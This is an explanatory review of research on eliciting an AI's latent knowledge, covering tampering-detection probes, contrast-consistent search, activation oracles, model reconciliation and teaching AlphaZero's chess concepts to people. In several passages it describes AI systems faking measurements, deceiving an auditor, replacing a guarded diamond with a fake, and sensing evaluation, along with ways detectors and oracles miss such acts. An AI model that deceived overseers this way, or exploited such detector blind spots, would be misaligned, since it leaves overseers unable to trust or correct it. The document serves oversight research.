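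One method used failed tampering as a clue. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another doesn't, someone may have faked only one. The researchers trained a probe to recognise such disagreements, hoping it would also react to programs where someone had faked all three measurements.

This and three other methods beat simple baselines on the diamond programs. The paper's text describes a clear gap between these methods and a detector trained on the true labels, but its summary table describes them as coming close to that detector.

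Results on the other datasets were mixed. One contained stories written by GPT-4 about an AI that must earn a certain profit and may deceive an auditor instead. The probe for failed tampering worked best but was still far from perfect, and some simpler probes tended to rate faked profits as more genuine than real ones. In another, the task was to judge whether a program that passed all its tests was correct, and no method performed nearly as well as a detector trained on true labels.

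The method that looks for disagreements needs tampering attempts that partly fail, and an AI that only carries out perfect attacks would not provide any. The researchers also wrote all the attacks on the diamond programs by hand, so people understand each one. These datasets only test whether a detector can find a hidden fact that people have a concept for.

### Probes that learn without labels

If human labels invite a reporter to copy people, one response is to train a probe without them. Contrast-consistent search, or CCS, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. If the probe gives the statement a probability p⁺ and its negation p⁻, CCS looks for a probe that minimises

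(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. The second pushes one of them towards 0, so the probe can't output 0.5 every time. A probe that always assigns 1 to true statements and 0 to false ones gets a perfect score of 0.

But many other probes score just as well. Suppose each question comes in a "yes" version and a "no" version. A probe could give 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" whenever the question mentions a European city, and do the reverse for every other question. Its two probabilities for each question always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so it also gets a perfect score, though it has learnt only which questions mention European cities.

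Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the consistency condition. They showed experimentally that existing methods of this kind could pick up the most prominent feature in the activations instead of what the model knew. They expect later methods to have similar trouble, such as in separating a model's own knowledge from that of a character it is simulating.

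The experiments with Alice and Bob support the same conclusion. When Mallen and colleagues trained CCS on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, as its inventors intended. For a second unsupervised method, the figure fell from 54% to 36%. Removing human labels therefore removed one cause of copying people, but did not make the probes follow the truth reliably. These studies also concern knowledge that people can already describe.

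### Turning activations into sentences

A probe answers only the question it was trained on. More recent tools accept questions in ordinary language, which makes them closer to ARC's reporter. LatentQA (Pan et al., 2024) trains one language model to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025) develops the idea further.

An activation oracle starts as a copy of the target, the model that researchers want to study. Researchers give the oracle a prompt containing a question and a placeholder, and add the target's activations to the oracle's own at the placeholder. They then train a small set of extra weights so that the oracle answers correctly. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the usual training combines the conversations from LatentQA, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the words that came before or after the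 activations.

Karvonen and colleagues trained oracles for four models on about a million examples each. Training took ten hours on an H100 chip for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 90 hours on an H200 for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. This adds little to the resources needed to train such models, as ARC requires of a reporter. They also used each oracle, without retraining it, on altered versions of its target. This is a harder test because an altered model may have knowledge or behavior that the original, and therefore the oracle, lacks.

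*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is being tested or is in real use. An oracle may favour whichever option comes last in the question, so the researchers ask in both orders and average the results. Suppose, for illustration, that the oracle's score for "evaluation" exceeds its score for "deployment" by 2.5 when "evaluation" comes last and by 0.5 when it comes first. The average is 1.5, and the effect of the order cancels out. However, the oracle might answer "evaluation" just because the text looks like a test. Changing the order can't reveal whether the model itself had reached that conclusion.

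### Whose knowledge is in the sentence?

An oracle has already learnt a great deal about the world before it sees any activations. Suppose a model has learnt, wrongly, that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. A researcher gives an oracle the model's activations from a sentence about the tower and asks which city the model places it in. The oracle might recognise the tower and answer "Paris" from its own training, which would misreport what the model has learnt. If the model had learnt the correct city, the same answer would look like a success, even if the oracle had still relied on its own training.

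*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests for this problem. Privileged information here means something about the target model that the describing model can't get from the target's input. The researchers compared descriptions based on activations with answers from a model that saw only that input. On some tasks, the activations seemed to add nothing, so a good score there is weak evidence that the describing model has read the target's internal state.

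They also had Ministral describe activations from Llama 3, a model from a different family. Using two models with different knowledge should make it easier to tell which model's knowledge a sentence contains. The researchers call this an intriguing opportunity but say it needs more work.

An oracle can also reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer by reading that text, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls text inversion. For the SmartVault, the equivalent oracle would reconstruct the forecast footage and report what a viewer would conclude, as a human simulator does. Training an oracle to predict nearby words could make text inversion easier, because it teaches the oracle to recover text.

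The paper lists other faults in current oracles, including vague answers, invented details and no way to verify that an answer reflects the activations. As a partial remedy, it proposes improvements such as better training conversations, activations from several layers and positions at once, and text that the target wrote itself.

Researchers can make text inversion less useful by keeping the answer out of the text. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to play a game like Taboo, in which it describes a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the model's training examples for the game or in its prompt. Methods that examined the model's internals recovered the word, but so did methods that used only its behaviour, so the game doesn't show that people need to read activations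 to extract a hidden word.

An oracle might also fail to report something that is there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines blind spots for particular concepts. The researchers trained one oracle on activations from the ordinary Qwen3-8B and others on activations from versions that had learnt to play Taboo. They kept the rest of the training the same, so differences between the oracles should come from the models they learnt to read. If an oracle can acquire such a blind spot, an overseer shouldn't treat its silence about tampering as proof that the camera is working.

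*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model instead of using a separate decoder. The persona can use the model's internal states when it answers. The paper cites earlier findings that models explain their own computations better than other models do. Using the same model might therefore reduce the risk that an answer reflects a different model's knowledge. But a persona that learns from human judgements could still learn to say what people expect, so the original ambiguity remains.

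### Familiar questions about unfamiliar models

The questions in these studies are about things people have words for, such as a secret word, a city or whether a test is under way. None tests whether an oracle can describe a concept that people lack. Oracles learn from answers in human language, so an oracle might describe such a concept with the nearest familiar word, and an overseer would have no obvious way to notice.

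In narrow elicitation, an oracle has to answer familiar questions truthfully when the model's own concepts are unfamiliar, but it doesn't have to describe those concepts. These experiments don't test even this narrower task. They use language models trained on human writing, and the successful probes show that some human concepts are already easy to read in these models. A test of ARC's hard case would need a model in which "diamond" is a complicated function of everything the model represents, and a way to check the answer that doesn't rely on what people would believe.

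## Can people be taught an AI's own concepts?

In narrow elicitation, the AI fits its answers to the overseer's existing understanding of the world. An AI could instead try to change that understanding by correcting a mistaken belief or teaching a concept the overseer lacks. Christiano and colleagues doubt that it would be practical to teach people everything a powerful AI knows, but researchers have made several more limited attempts at teaching.

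### The smallest correction that justifies a plan

The least ambitious kind of teaching corrects a person's beliefs in terms the person already uses. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot whose plan is best according to its own model, while a person watching believes another plan would be better. Each model is a list of statements about the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost. An explanation is a set of changes to the person's model, and finding one is called model reconciliation.

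If π is the robot's plan and M is the person's model after the changes, the explanation is complete when

C(π, M) = C*(M)

Here C(π, M) is the cost of the plan π under M, and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan possible under M. Every change must bring the person's model closer to the robot's, so the robot cannot make up a reason. A complete explanation with the fewest changes is called "minimally complete".

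Suppose a delivery robot goes to the printer room through the lobby, which takes 45 seconds. The person watching thinks the main corridor would take 20 seconds and a side passage 30. Unlike the person, the robot knows that boxes block the main corridor, the side passage is locked, and the kitchen lights are off.

| What the robot tells the person | Quickest route in the person's model |
|---|---|
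| Nothing | Main corridor, 20 seconds |
| Boxes block the main corridor | Side passage, 30 seconds |
| Someone has locked the side passage | Main corridor, 20 seconds |
| The kitchen lights are off | Main corridor, 20 seconds |
| Boxes block the corridor and someone has locked the passage | Lobby, 45 seconds |

No single correction is enough, so the robot has to give two. It doesn't need to mention the kitchen.

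The researchers' search works the same way. It starts from the person's model, changes one statement at a time, and checks whether the robot's plan is now the best one under the changed model. It tries smaller sets of changes before larger ones, and favors changes that affect an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the person expected. Ten differences between the models allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sets of corrections. On standard block-stacking problems, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three ways, but between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten. The explanations stayed short, with two or three corrections being enough in four block problems with ten differences. No people took part in these tests, because the researchers made each "human" model by deleting random parts of the robot's.

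A short explanation may no longer be enough once the listener learns more. The Fetch robot has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, and tucking its arm also makes it crouch. Someone who knows none of this will accept the tuck if told that moving requires a tucked arm. If they later learn that moving also requires crouching, they will wonder why the robot doesn't crouch as a separate step. The robot could have avoided this by saying that tucking makes it crouch and that moving requires crouching. Chakraborti and colleagues also search for the shortest explanation that no further correction can overturn. In the block problems, that explanation took three to five changes.

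Several explanations may have the same length, and the search has no criterion for choosing among them. However, the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value theoretically equivalent explanations differently.

An overseer who relied on narrow elicitation would ask whether the robot will reach the printer room and whether it will damage anything on the way. They could approve the plan while still believing the corridor was clear. With model reconciliation, they would also learn why the robot avoided the corridor and what to expect next time.

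However, the search stops as soon as the robot's plan looks best, which is too early for someone who has to decide whether to allow the plan. Suppose the robot will knock over a vase in the lobby, and neither model includes a penalty for breaking it. The two corrections about the corridor and the passage are true and are enough to make the plan look best, so the explanation need not mention the vase. A direct question about damage would reveal that the vase will be broken.

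Chakraborti and his co-authors assume that the robot knows the person's model, that both models use the same format, and that the person can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. These assumptions are plausible in the corridor example. In the SmartVault, the method could add a statement about transistors to the owner's list, but the owner wouldn't understand it.

### When the vocabulary is missing a word

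Some of the same researchers later considered what to do when people and an AI lack a common vocabulary. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) let the AI reason internally in whatever form works best and talk to people in a separate vocabulary they already understand. The AI learns each term from examples that people have labelled, then uses the terms to build an approximate model of its own decisions.

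The vocabulary will usually be incomplete. Suppose the delivery robot avoids a corridor because its wheels slip on the polished floor, but the only relevant terms it shares with its user are "blocked", "locked" and "dark". When the user asks why it didn't take the corridor, it can't explain its choice in these terms. An earlier system from the same group treats such a failure as a sign that a term is missing. The robot could then highlight the floor in a picture, and the user could supply the word "slippery".

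A vocabulary can also be incomplete without anyone noticing. If every polished floor the robot has seen was also badly lit, it might settle on "dark" as its explanation, which would be false but fit all its data. Kambhampati and colleagues warn of a similar error when an AI interprets a person's demonstrations using too few concepts, and suggest that the AI should always stay somewhat uncertain about its interpretation.

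The robot's user already had the concept "slippery" and only needed a prompt, but a superhuman AI might need a concept that none of its users has. For that case, the researchers suggest borrowing methods from intelligent tutoring systems (computer programs that teach students), but they don't work out the details. They also argue that exchanging raw data, such as images and videos, takes too much mental effort for people in complex tasks. But when researchers set out to teach people concepts from AlphaZero, they used examples with very little verbal explanation.

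### Lessons from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learnt chess without human games, so some of what it knows may be new to people. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such knowledge and tried to teach it to grandmasters. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task, and represent it as a vector v with one entry for each activation in a layer of the network. If z is the list of activations for a chess position, a higher value of v · z means the concept is more strongly present.

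They wanted concepts that explain a plan of several moves. AlphaZero's search compares many possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers took the preferred continuation and a worse one from the same position, and looked for a simple vector that scored the preferred one higher:

minimise |v₁| + … + |v_d|

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the worse continuation, and d is the number of activations in the layer. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition whatever the activations were, so it doesn't count as a concept. Suppose a tiny network had activations of (2, 5, 1) in the preferred continuation and (4, 3, 1) in the worse one. The vector (0, 1, 0) would score them 5 and 3, so the second activation might represent part of the reason for AlphaZero's choice.

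One comparison leaves many possible vectors. The researchers narrowed them down by adding worse continuations that branched off after the first or second move. They reversed the inequality to find plans meant to prevent something, and left out pairs of continuations that AlphaZero rated about equally.

To decide which layers to search, the researchers counted how many independent directions the network's activations covered for positions from AlphaZero's games and for positions from grandmasters' games. In two late layers, the activations covered more directions for AlphaZero's games, even though the positions themselves were less varied by the same measure. This suggests that the network was representing something in its own games that human games lack.

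Most of the vectors they found failed at least one of two tests. The first was whether a concept could be taught to a second AI that didn't already have it. The researchers showed the second AI positions that exemplified the concept, and kept the concept only if that AI then got better at playing such positions. The second test, for novelty, kept only concepts containing information that was present in AlphaZero's games but absent from human ones. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the study's 2023 preprint, reports that the first test removed 97.6% of the concepts and the second removed 27.1% of the rest. At those rates, about 240 of 10,000 candidates would pass the first test and about 175 would pass both.

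In one position that illustrates a surviving concept, most players would use White's rook to press the attack on Black's exposed king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This eases the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, yet it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but say such labels oversimplify.

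Schut and colleagues therefore taught by example. Their pupils were four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson, and their comments indicated that they understood and appreciated its plans. The researchers cautiously conclude that the results "suggest an improvement".

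That caution is justified, because the study had only four players and no control group. If the lesson had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would do better by luck one time in 16. The players could also have improved through practice, or because they had a better idea of what kind of answer the researchers wanted. For example, a grandmaster who has just seen several quiet retreats may distrust the obvious attack in the next position without knowing when a retreat is right. Researchers could test for this by giving another group the same amount of practice with AlphaZero's moves from randomly chosen positions. If that group improved as much, the original players' gains would have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style rather than from learning particular concepts.

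### New words for machine concepts

Chess players have words such as "fork" and "pin" for patterns they often discuss. Hewitt and colleagues propose such words for machine concepts, and want them to be general enough to use often but precise enough to be informative. "Doomscroll" meets this standard, but a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would be too specific to use often.

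They acknowledge that people can name a concept without understanding it. A chess beginner could memorise the name of one of AlphaZero's concepts and still not know when to use it. A new word is most useful for a concept just beyond what the learner can already grasp, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. World champions were promising pupils for AlphaZero because much of its chess may be within their reach.

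*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested whether a language model can learn a new word and then explain it. The researchers used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token it can read. The researchers added a new token with its own embedding and kept everything else in the model fixed. They paired requests containing the new token, such as "Give me a ___ answer", with answers that had a certain property, such as being one sentence long. Training then adjusted the new embedding until the requests made the model produce answers with that property.

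The model normally wrote about 43 sentences, and the training answers averaged 1.2. The researchers measured how much of such a gap a word closed:

(score with the word − normal score) / (score of the training answers − normal score)

The word for one-sentence answers closed 98% of the gap, and words for seven different properties closed 92% on average.

They then asked the model, Gemma, what its new words meant. One word made Gemma give wrong answers, though no training example contained a description of that effect. Gemma described these answers as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers checked such descriptions by putting each one in the request in place of the new word and measuring whether it had the same effect. They tested single-word synonyms from Gemma and longer descriptions that a second model, Gemini, wrote after reading Gemma's replies to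 twelve questions about each word.

| Property of the answers | Gap closed by the new word | By the long description | By the best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Full of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |

A figure above 100% means the effect was stronger than in the training answers. The long descriptions closed an average of 83% of the gap across all seven properties, so the model's accounts of what it had learnt were often useful. But Gemini may not have relied only on Gemma's explanation of each word. The researchers suspect that in the last case it also picked up on how often Gemma used "like" in its replies.

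During the check, Gemma also suggested "lack" as a synonym of the word for one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because models respond to them in a way that people wouldn't expect.

An overseer should therefore not treat this check as proof of a good explanation. It tests whether a description means the right thing to a model, and "lack" partly passes even though it would mislead a person. Researchers could test whether a description teaches people anything by having them read it and then pick out the answers it applies to.

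Most of these words also stood for properties that people had chosen and already understood. One came closer to a machine's own concept, because it referred to answers that were more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. A shared word can therefore give people control over a concept before they understand it, since they can use this one to request such answers without knowing what makes an answer probable under Gemini.

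### What players have learnt from superhuman programs

Players have studied with superhuman programs for years, so their games provide far more evidence than four grandmasters can. The clearest evidence comes from Go. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes earlier research which found that the quality of players' moves was fairly stable until a free deep-learning program appeared in early 2017. Quality then rose by two percentage points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players. Another study compared players who had access to such programs with players serving in the Korean Army, who did not. Only the players with access improved significantly, so the army players serve as something like the control group that the AlphaZero study lacked.

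The evidence from chess is less encouraging. Bilalić and colleagues analysed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players. They found that decision quality mostly improved steadily over four decades, and that the arrival of programs based on neural networks had no significant effect on the best players. However, the data end in 2021, only a few years after those programs appeared, and players at that level have little room to improve. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero's influence had made him "a very different player in terms of style", but a change in style does not necessarily mean better decisions.

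Go players are also still much weaker than the AI programs that teach them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) reports that amateurs and professionals have noticeably improved with AI tutors. But no human has reached an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it. Some of this gap comes from the program's ability to calculate, which lessons can't teach, so the gap doesn't measure how many concepts people have failed to learn.

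### Understanding or imitation?

A Go player can improve by memorising a program's moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) notes that human play has matched such programs' choices much more closely since 2017, and suggests that people may copy the programs' solutions and pass them on. Other researchers found that players also made more novel moves in this period, and that greater novelty was associated with better decisions. This suggests that players were doing more than repeating known sequences, although they may have copied some of the new moves directly from a program.

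The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study had to find moves in positions they hadn't seen, so they couldn't simply repeat moves they had been shown. Their comments also suggest some understanding. But the study counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice, so a player who had learnt to predict AlphaZero's moves would score as well as one who understood why they were good. A harder test would include positions where a concept seems to apply but using it would be a mistake.

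Good imitation is still useful to a chess player, because AlphaZero's moves win games, but it is much less useful to an overseer. If the SmartVault's owner only learns to predict which plans the AI prefers, they will approve those plans, including one that replaces the diamond with a fake. To catch that plan, they would have to understand enough to disagree with the AI, and none of these studies tests whether people can do that.

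### What the filters leave out

Schut and colleagues selected concepts that were likely to be teachable, which was sensible because they wanted to find out whether teaching was possible at all. So we can't infer much from their result about the concepts they dropped. Many of the 97.6% may not have been real concepts, since the pupil also learns nothing from a random vector. But a real concept that is too complex to learn from examples would fail the test too. The test can't distinguish between the two, so we can't treat 97.6% as the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that people can't learn.

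The pupil in that test was also an AI. People may be unable to learn some of the concepts it learned, and might learn some that it missed. The search had already excluded any concept that doesn't correspond to a single direction in one layer, and it favoured concepts that use few activations. The "messy" concepts that ARC worries about are unlikely to meet these conditions.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) gives some reason to think that a strong chess program may rely on unfamiliar representations. It examines a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers represented human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but this fell to 50–65% in deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. But as with the probes of AlphaZero, a low score doesn't prove that the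 network lacks the concept.

An overseer can't choose which concepts a plan depends on, so a teacher who skips a concept that proves too hard may leave out one the overseer needs. For example, a plan that fakes the SmartVault's footage may rely on the skipped concept.
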